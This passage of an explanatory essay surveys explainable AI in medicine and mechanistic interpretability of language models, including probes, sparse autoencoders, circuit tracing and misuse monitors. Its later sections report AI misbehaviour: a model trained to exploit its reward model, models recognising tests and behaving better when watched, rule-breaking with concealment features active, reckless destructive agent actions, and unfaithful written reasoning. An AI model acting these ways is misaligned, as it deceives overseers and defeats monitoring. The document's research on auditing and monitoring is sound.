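Later evidence doesn't show much benefit for experts from adding explanations to AI predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was too small to distinguish from chance. The three conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

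Another study in the review tested three kinds of explanation on 118 people who weren't clinicians. They preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different result. These scored higher than LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But more trust helps only if the model is trustworthy, and Jabbour's participants trusted the biased models too much.

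### Using heatmaps to flag suspect predictions

A computer, rather than a doctor, could compare explanations. In *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on networks that inspect photographs of electrical parts for surface defects. Their method uses two kinds of heatmap to look for defects that the network has missed. Grad-CAM produces one map for "defect" and another for "no defect", while FullGrad highlights anything noticeable, regardless of the label.

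When a part is sound, the FullGrad map should look more like the "no defect" map. When the network has overlooked a defect, the FullGrad map should fall on the defect and look more like the "defect" map. Dong and colleagues turn each map into a highlighted area and measure the overlap of two areas by IoU, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Their score is

ΔIoU = IoU(defect map, FullGrad map) − IoU(no-defect map, FullGrad map)

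The method flags an image as suspect if this exceeds 0.2. In the larger test, the network had passed 906 parts as sound, of which 19 were defective. The results depended on the version of the method:

| Check | Missed defects caught | Sound parts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence below 95% | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| Heatmap comparison | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| Heatmap comparison after altering the images to exaggerate possible defects | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |

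Dong and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that heatmaps can reveal these errors and confidence can't, because the heatmap method flagged five times as many parts. With either method, about 13% of the flagged parts were defective. A fairer test would be to loosen the confidence cutoff until both methods flagged the same number of parts, then count the defects each caught.

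With a different network, the altered-image version caught all 14 missed defects, but it also flagged 631 of 881 sound parts. An inspector who rechecked the same number of parts at random would have caught about ten of the 14.

The idea is still worth pursuing because it targets confident errors, which ordinary selective prediction lets through. In the hypothetical hospital, it would probably work best on findings that the network detects weakly but that don't change its prediction. If the network has never learned what a collapsed lung looks like without a chest tube, neither heatmap is likely to highlight the collapse.

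### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start. She argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then compute the same thing as the black box and people could use it instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users generally don't know where. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one case in ten.

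Two models can also give the same outputs while relying on different inputs, so a model that matches a black box's outputs may not show how it reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a program used in American bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

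She also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, the map explaining why a photograph might show a Siberian husky is nearly the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

Crook and colleagues accept much of this but reject the conclusion that post hoc explanations are useless. An explanation can leave things out and still be right about what it includes. A hospital can reject a pneumonia detector just by knowing that the detector depends on the marker, and a complete account might make that fact harder to find. This reply is fair when an explanation exposes a fault, but weaker when someone uses an explanation to show that a model is sound, because the explanation could have left out a fault.

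### The asthma patients

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from work on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, had an AUC of 0.77.

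Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the records because hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A system that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that made their risk look low. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others they couldn't see, so they decided against using it on patients.

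In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an interpretable model of the form

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function f can be nonlinear, but it depends on only one feature, so a doctor can view it as a graph. The study's model also allowed a few pairs of features to interact. It learned the asthma pattern again, but this time doctors could find the graph for asthma and correct or remove it. The model was about as accurate as the best black boxes in the comparison.

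An ordinary test set wouldn't have revealed the danger, because its asthma patients had also received intensive care. SHAP values for the neural network might have revealed it by giving asthma a negative value, but nobody could have corrected the network by editing a single graph. Even with an interpretable model, somebody who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to recognise the pattern as dangerous. The philosopher Alex John London concludes instead that developers should have validated the model for the decision it was meant to support.

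### Is there a price in accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the methods she compared differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped more than the choice of method, because it let the team find errors in the data and better variables.

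Her main example is a model of three rules that matches COMPAS in accuracy. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Neither COMPAS nor the three rules take into account how serious the current crime is. A judge can see this by reading the rules, but may not know that it is also true of COMPAS.

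Rudin's more general argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If L(f) is a model's error and L* is the lowest error anyone has achieved, consider all models with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

for some small ε. She expects this group, known as the Rashomon set, to contain at least one simple model whenever it is large. On this view, developers who can't find an accurate interpretable model often haven't looked hard enough.

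A large group of equally accurate models doesn't necessarily include an interpretable one. The fifty image networks that D'Amour and colleagues compared were about equally accurate, and all were black boxes. Training more networks of the same kind wouldn't have made an interpretable one any more likely. The existence of many accurate models is a reason to search for a simple one, but the search may fail.

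On tabular clinical data, large comparisons mostly support her. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more flexible machine learning methods for predicting patient outcomes. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, they found no difference in AUC on average. The flexible methods had higher AUCs only in comparisons at high risk of bias, such as those that tested the two methods differently.

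In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that collections of decision trees generally beat deep networks on 45 medium-sized tabular datasets. This weakens the case for deep learning on tabular data, but it doesn't show that a single readable tree would have done as well, because hundreds of trees combined are also a black box.

### Images and language

X-rays and text are harder because their raw features mean nothing individually. No radiologist could judge a rule about the brightness of one pixel, however simple the rule was. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand, but performance stayed poor until networks learned their own. They conclude that some tasks probably depend on patterns too complex for a simple model. If a readable model of language could match a network's accuracy, decades of work would probably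 have come closer to finding it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. The strong kind uses a simple model throughout, such as a short decision tree. Grote doubts that it can replace deep learning where deep learning performs very well. The moderate kind puts readable parts into a deep network. BagNets, for instance, divide a picture into small patches, score each one with a network and add up the scores. A map of the scores therefore shows what each patch actually contributed to the total, although each score still comes from a black box. BagNets came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

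Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, took a similar approach to breast X-rays in 2021. Their network compares the edge of a lump with typical examples it has learned, and shows the doctor both. Radiologists had marked the edges on some of the training images, and training penalised the network for using other regions. Its AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that nobody knew how an unconstrained network would have done on the same task, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by making the network interpretable.

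He favours the approach but raises further doubts about it. As Lipton had pointed out, even a simple type of model is hard to follow when it is large enough, so interpretability is a matter of degree. The line between built-in and post hoc explanations is also unclear, because it isn't obvious why a heatmap should be more faithful when a developer builds it into the last layers than when a separate program adds it afterwards. And people can miss faults even in simple models if they get too much information at once. The clinicians who overlooked a biased model's heatmap might have overlooked a bad rule as well.

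Grote considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an empirical question, and the answer could differ between tasks as new models appear. If a doctor has to choose, Grote prefers a model that performs consistently across hospitals to one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. That preference is sensible, but it assumes that interpretable models are more consistent, which he acknowledges still needs testing.

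### Which option fits which use

A buyer can start by training the best available interpretable model and a black box on the same data, then comparing their most harmful errors. Suppose the hypothetical hospital wants to use age, temperature, oxygen level and blood tests to decide which pneumonia patients can go home. If the interpretable model wrongly sends home 21 of 1,000 high-risk patients and the black box 20, the hospital should choose the interpretable model, because a difference of one patient could easily be luck and doctors could find and correct a pattern like the one for asthma in that model.

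For the X-ray reader, the same comparison might favour the network. If a fully readable model missed 20 in 100 urgent findings and the network missed 5, choosing the readable model would mean missing 300 more patients a year. A partly readable network would be worth testing as a middle option.

Some decisions justify using an interpretable model even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues use the example of a hospital that has too few dialysis machines and ranks patients by predicted kidney damage. Patients have a claim to know the rules beforehand, so Babic and colleagues would accept a somewhat less accurate model to make the procedure fair. They make an exception for a network that detects irregular heartbeats, where a correct diagnosis matters more than being able to follow the calculation. Bail decisions resemble the dialysis case because a defendant should be able to challenge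 the reasons, and Rudin's three rules suggest that a readable model may be just as accurate there.

When only a black box is accurate enough, post hoc explanations are most useful to the people who build and test it. They should treat each explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a heatmap for a collapsed lung highlights the chest tube, testers can erase the tube from the image and rerun the network to see whether its score changes. They can then count how many collapsed lungs it misses in patients who never had a tube. A heatmap that highlights the lung isn't enough to show that the network is reliable, because it doesn't show which features of the lung the network used.

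Before the hospital puts heatmaps on its radiologists' screens, it should repeat Jabbour's experiment with its own staff and include some predictions it knows are wrong. If the radiologists catch no more of those errors with the heatmaps than without, the hospital shouldn't count the heatmaps as a safeguard.

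## Inspecting the insides of large models

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps relate a model's output to parts of its input, while mechanistic interpretability examines what the network computes in between. Most mechanistic interpretability research now concerns language models. The hypothetical hospital might use a language model to draft a report for each X-ray, and would worry about drafts mentioning findings that aren't visible in the image.

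In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. So far, one of the simplest methods has the best record in practical use.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates the list, also using the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Anyone with the model's files can record the activations, but a customer who only sends text and receives answers cannot.

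A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives the recipe: pick a layer, record its activations x for many labelled inputs, and train the classifier to predict the label. A common form is

P(label) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds one weight for each activation. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. The hospital could train a probe on drafts that radiologists had marked as accurate or as containing an invented finding.

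If the probe works, the activations contain the information it needs, but the model may not use that information. For example, a model may encode a patient's sex without this affecting the draft. A monitor can still work if the information reliably accompanies the error. But the probe may also have learned a shortcut, as the X-ray networks did. A probe for harmful requests might only be detecting alarming words, so testers should compare it with a text-only classifier on prompts whose wording doesn't reveal whether the request is harmful.

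### Why one neuron carries many concepts

In 2015 and 2016, researchers found neurons in older language networks that each tracked one thing, such as quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most neurons are harder to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, attribute this to superposition, meaning that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

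Two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activity:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 1 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Chest tube | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The reading for a concept is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept's row. When only a fracture is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The reading for fracture is then 1, and the other two are −0.5, which max(0, z) turns into zero. When a fracture and pneumonia are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5, so this method works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Neuron 1 helps represent all three concepts, so its value alone doesn't reveal which is present.

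Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so the overlap is smaller in large models, which have more dimensions. When d is 3,584, it is less than 0.02. A layer of that size could hold many more than 3,584 concepts with little interference, provided that only a few are active at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo this sharing. It converts the activations x into a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

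h = max(0, W_enc·x + b)

x′ = W_dec·h

Training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + α · Σ|hᵢ|

The squared difference penalises inaccurate copies. The sum penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features. A larger α gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Developers also have to limit the size of the numbers in W_dec, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging W_dec to compensate.

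Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a Gemma 2 layer that has 3,584 activations. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and suggests a description, such as "references to London".

A feature's label may not describe what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the meaning suggested by the text that activates a feature with the meaning suggested by the effect of changing it. The two differed for 70.7% of the features for which they could establish both reliably. A hospital that suppressed a feature labelled "pneumonia" might therefore change something else in the draft.

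An autoencoder can also rebuild activations well from the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model because nobody has a list of its true features.

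### Changing a feature to test its role

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it while the model runs. They add Δh to the feature, rebuild the activations as W_dec·(h + Δh), and run the remaining layers. If the feature's label is right, the output should change accordingly.

Tatsat and Shater, who work at the bank Barclays, tried this with features for credit risk. According to *Beyond the black box*, Bochman's (2026) notes on a talk by Tatsat, the model then gave more weight to signs such as a lower credit score, and its ratings of financial sentences moved closer to those of human annotators. This is a gain in accuracy on one task, but writing "consider credit risk" in the prompt might achieve as much, so a fair test would compare the two.

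Another test, called patching, uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Researchers copy an activation from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes. Tatsat and Shater applied this to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and found that a few components in two of its 12 layers had the most influence on whether it predicted a share price to rise or fall.

Negative results are harder to interpret. Suppose two parts of a network can each detect a chest tube, and either is enough to produce the diagnosis. Switching off either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that neither contributes. Testing every pair would reveal the duplication, but 1,000 parts make about 500,000 pairs, and testing pairs would also fail if a third part could detect the tube.

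### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes between a question and an answer. In a method that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, researchers train a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from sparse features. They run a prompt through it and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then remove the weak connections to produce a diagram, and test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

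For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

However, each diagram covers only one prompt, and the researchers found the diagrams satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowing how a model reached one correct answer doesn't establish how often it gets such questions wrong. The replacement model can also reach the same answer as the original through different computations, which is Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another. Circuit tracing has produced testable hypotheses, but it has not yet lowered the failure rate of any high-stakes system.

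### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could outperform existing methods on a useful task. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, including requests worded to get past its refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, which disguised harmful intent in different ways. They expected autoencoder features to do well on the new data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less able to learn shortcuts.

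An ordinary linear probe on the activations generalized better than probes on autoencoder features, with an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information.

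The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this shortcut and others before training the final probes, so the autoencoders may have contributed to the linear probe's excellent result, even though it outperformed them.

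Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such faults about as well. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, though they still expected the autoencoders to help with unexplained failures. The extra layer of interpretation made the misuse detector worse, which matters because companies need to detect misuse, although one task can't settle the value of a method.

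### Plausible findings from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same complaint about research on neural networks. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and compared its activations with whether each review was positive. Some activations appeared to track the sentiment, and a simple probe predicted it more accurately than chance.

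If a researcher tests 600 activations and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 30 will pass by luck. A standard statistical correction removes most of these. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as luck, because a random network still carries information about the words in its input. The probe can use that information even though the network has not computed the sentiment.

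The paper cites similar results for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, all of which can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Findings from trained networks may still be true, but a plausible explanation isn't enough, so researchers should run the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the result from the trained network is stronger than those from all 20 of 20 randomised versions, the probability that this is luck alone is at most 1 in 21, just under 5%.

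Beating a random network is a low bar, and doing so doesn't solve what the paper considers the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same measurements equally well. Publishing only one of them is an arbitrary choice, and the others could predict something quite different for the next patient. The paper recommends reporting all of them or running further interventions to tell them apart.

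### Looking for a planted flaw

Auditors can test their methods on a model with a known flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks in the program that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then asked four teams, who didn't know about this training, to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams could inspect the model's internals and training data, and all three found the flaw. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find the flaw.

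This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much inspecting the model's internals helped, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders and also searched the training data and questioned the model directly. Luck is another possible explanation, since there were only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with limited access.

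Later work separates the two kinds of access better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They gave this tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately flawed model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

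The descriptions need checking, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truth. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, these exercises measure whether an auditor finds a flaw that is really there, which the auditor's customers would want to know.

### Audits before release

Anthropic now inspects its models' internals before releasing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although it had not written this. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

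If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its failure rate will be lower in testing than in use, however many cases the testers run. Inspecting the model's internals can show testers that their measured rate may not hold in use, but it doesn't give them the correct rate.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of part of the card, lists some of the autoencoder features the company examined, including "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, another summary in the set, reports that features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The company also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model as an agent.

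In June, Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its internal analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions at the time. This helps with diagnosis, because a model that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden may need clearer instructions, but these won't help if the model already recognises the rule and breaks it. The finding makes the model more dependable only if developers use it to change the model or restrict its actions, and then measure fewer failures.

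Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team once aimed mainly to fully understand neural networks and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months. Its tasks include finding the causes of real incidents.

### Probes in products

Linear probes and closely related methods are the furthest along in practical use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of the service, but a probe reuses activations the first model already computes. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

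Simple probes worked poorly on long prompts because they average their scores over all tokens. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. One of the new designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so it can still detect a short harmful passage.

Kramár and colleagues also tried selective prediction, in which a language model handled the cases the probe was uncertain about. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. It didn't greatly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their requests.

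These probes are the clearest case where reading a model's internals has made a deployed system safer and been practical to run. But they explain very little, because a probe is a list of thousands of weights, which is no easier to understand than the activations it reads. Google can rely on a probe only because it has tested how often the probe is wrong.

Using a probe in a live service also takes ordinary engineering. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software in which some probes can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. The operator has to choose whether to let an answer through or stop it when a probe doesn't respond in time. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that tiny numerical differences between computing set-ups don't harm probes that read prompts. Replacing the model is a bigger change, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite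 Rotation* reports that probes can carry over to some successors. Transfer to models changed by reinforcement learning alone couldn't be tested, because the available ones had barely changed.

### Monitoring financial AI at Barclays

In 2025, Tatsat and Shater wrote that financial firms had not yet widely adopted mechanistic interpretability. One of their proposals was a system to warn of hallucinations. As Bochman describes it, software measures the activity of a set of finance-related features while a chatbot answers a financial question. If the activity is below a threshold, the system adds information to the prompt or requires citations before giving the answer.

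The idea is easy to try on a model whose weights are available, but finance features mostly indicate that the model is processing financial material. They might therefore activate strongly even when a chatbot invents a company's quarterly profit. The bank would need to count how many false answers and how many true ones fall below the threshold, then compare the result with a method that uses only the text.

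In a financial experiment, *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) selected 24 features that responded to sentences about risk and gave a model documents that either did or didn't contain a particular risk. Where the risk appeared in the text, activity in these features was 30 to 60 times the neutral level. At the point where the model made its decision, the features looked the same for both kinds of document, even in tests where the risk had affected the decision. A monitor that watched those features only at that point would have missed the risk's influence on the decision.

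Barclays has since built a research system that reads the internals of agents based on language models and flags risky actions before they happen, as Mannix (2026) describes in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*. Intervening at that point is more useful than intervening after a payment has left the bank. To rely on the system, a bank would need to know what share of risky actions it catches and how many harmless ones it delays.

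### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the easiest explanation to use. Unlike a heatmap, it can be part of the computation, because the model reads what it has written as it continues. But it may leave out something that influenced the answer, or describe steps the model didn't take.

Ameisen's colleagues traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't match the computation.

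In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers could check the explanations because they knew what had influenced the answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also concludes that explanations written by language models are often unfaithful.

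Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is an argument for developing monitors that read activations.

Written reasoning is still worth reading. If the hospital's model writes that it is guessing about a fracture, a radiologist should check the draft. The radiologist should check the X-ray even if the model gives a careful argument for the fracture.

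### From finding flaws to bounding errors

Inspecting a model's internals can provide strong evidence that it has a flaw. If an auditor changes a suspicious feature, sees the harmful behaviour change and then reproduces that behaviour in an ordinary test, that one case is enough to confirm the flaw. A clean inspection is much weaker evidence that a model has no flaw, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, an autoencoder may lack the relevant feature, and a second circuit may do the same job as the one the auditor examined.

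A clean audit is more reassuring when the method catches a larger share of flaws. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw. If a method that catches 95% of such flaws finds none in a model, the chance that the model has one falls to about 0.6%. If the method catches only half, the chance is still 5.3%. Under the zero-failure formula, auditors would have to find 59 out of 59 independently chosen flaws to claim a 95% catch rate, but the 2025 exercise had only one flaw.

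For an explanation of a model's computation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a measure of error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q)

Here e is the explanation and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would output with a feature switched off. Researchers would have to state which questions they drew and from what inputs, then give an uncertainty range for L. Even a small L would bound only the explanation's error. The hospital would still have to link the explanation to actual mistakes to learn how often patients receive a wrong report.

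A probe offers a more direct route. Suppose the language model drafts 100,000 reports a year, and a probe for invented findings flags F of them. If the probe misses at most a share m of the faulty drafts, then

missed faulty drafts ≤ F · m/(1 − m)

because the faulty drafts it catches can't outnumber the drafts it flags. If the probe catches all of 299 known faulty drafts, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that m is below 1%. With 1,000 flags a year, it would then expect to miss at most about ten faulty drafts.

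If 1 draft in 100 is faulty, radiologists would need to read about 30,000 drafts to find those 299 faulty ones. Planting invented findings in good drafts would be much quicker, but the probe might detect planted errors more easily than the model's own. If it caught only half of the model's own errors, the limit would rise from ten missed drafts to 1,000.

Radiologists could check by rereading a random sample of the drafts that the probe hadn't flagged. If a sample of 2,995 contained no invented findings, the hospital could claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged drafts were faulty, or at most 99 a year. The same check would support the same claim for a monitor that read only the text.

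## Deciding whether proven performance is enough without an explanation

Google relies on its misuse probes because engineers have counted their errors, even though nobody can follow the thousands of weights inside them. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical hospital might not need to know how its network reads an X-ray if tests and safeguards keep misses below 20 a year. Several researchers and philosophers think good evidence of performance is enough, at least in medicine.

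### The case for relying on tests

In December 2017, the machine learning conference NIPS, now called NeurIPS, held a debate on whether interpretability is necessary, as part of a symposium on interpretable machine learning (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). LeCun argued against the need for interpretability, saying that testing is what matters in the end and that people took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, replied that people can find some faults in the testing itself only when they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

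Alex John London made the argument more fully in 2019, starting with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. Doctors also gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by bone marrow transplants, because of a mistaken theory of how the drugs act. Researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting it to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those taking it were developing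 lung cancer and dying at higher rates. London concludes that in medicine a carefully measured result is often more trustworthy than the theory meant to explain it.

He therefore objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his charge that without evidence of some offsetting benefit, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". The hypothetical hospital described earlier would miss 300 more urgent findings a year if it chose the fully readable X-ray model over the network.

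London requires more than accuracy, though. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which developers have validated it. He also wants developers to look for the conditions in which the system fails, compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from the theory of knowledge. Buijsman (2026) describes their view, computational reliabilism, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an AI system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can explain that process. Reliability here depends not only on test scores but also on how developers specified, coded and maintained the system, and on whether experts consider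 its inputs relevant. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would therefore not count as reliable, even with a good test score, because experts don't accept facial structure as a sign of criminality.

This extra condition is sensible, but it makes the theory less independent of explanation than it seems. Anyone can see that the criminality program uses faces. An X-ray is a suitable input for detecting pneumonia, but the network can go wrong by using the metal token in the corner of the image. To check that the network relies on relevant evidence, the hospital must learn something about how it works, or at least test it with the token removed.

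Regulators already accept black-box models. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that a substantial share of the AI-based medical devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration used such models.

### Explanations for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a narrower argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2021 medical journal article. They doubt that current explanation methods help a doctor decide about one patient, and prefer thorough validation. Ghassemi had given some of the reasons in a 2020 talk, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* summarises. She cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula.

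Ghassemi's research suggests that doctors' suspicion of AI offers little protection against bad advice. Experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their decisions just as much as advice they believed came from a human. Ghassemi wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. She would use explanations mainly in audits, to look for flaws and biases across many cases.

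Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the single-patient objection applies mostly to certain kinds of data, such as images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same area. Each entry in a health record, however, has a plain meaning. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level as the main reason for a prediction, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense. The doctor may also notice that the model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless.

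That reply seems right, but it doesn't justify heatmaps for X-rays, and it supports explanations for records only if they accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

### What the pneumonia test should have measured

London defends the model in the asthma case, the standard example against black boxes. He says it was right about what could be learned from its data. Patients with asthma were less likely to die, given the intensive care they usually received. A hospital could use such a prediction to find patients who are still at high risk under standard treatment and might need more. It would be a mistake to use it to decide who can do without hospital care.

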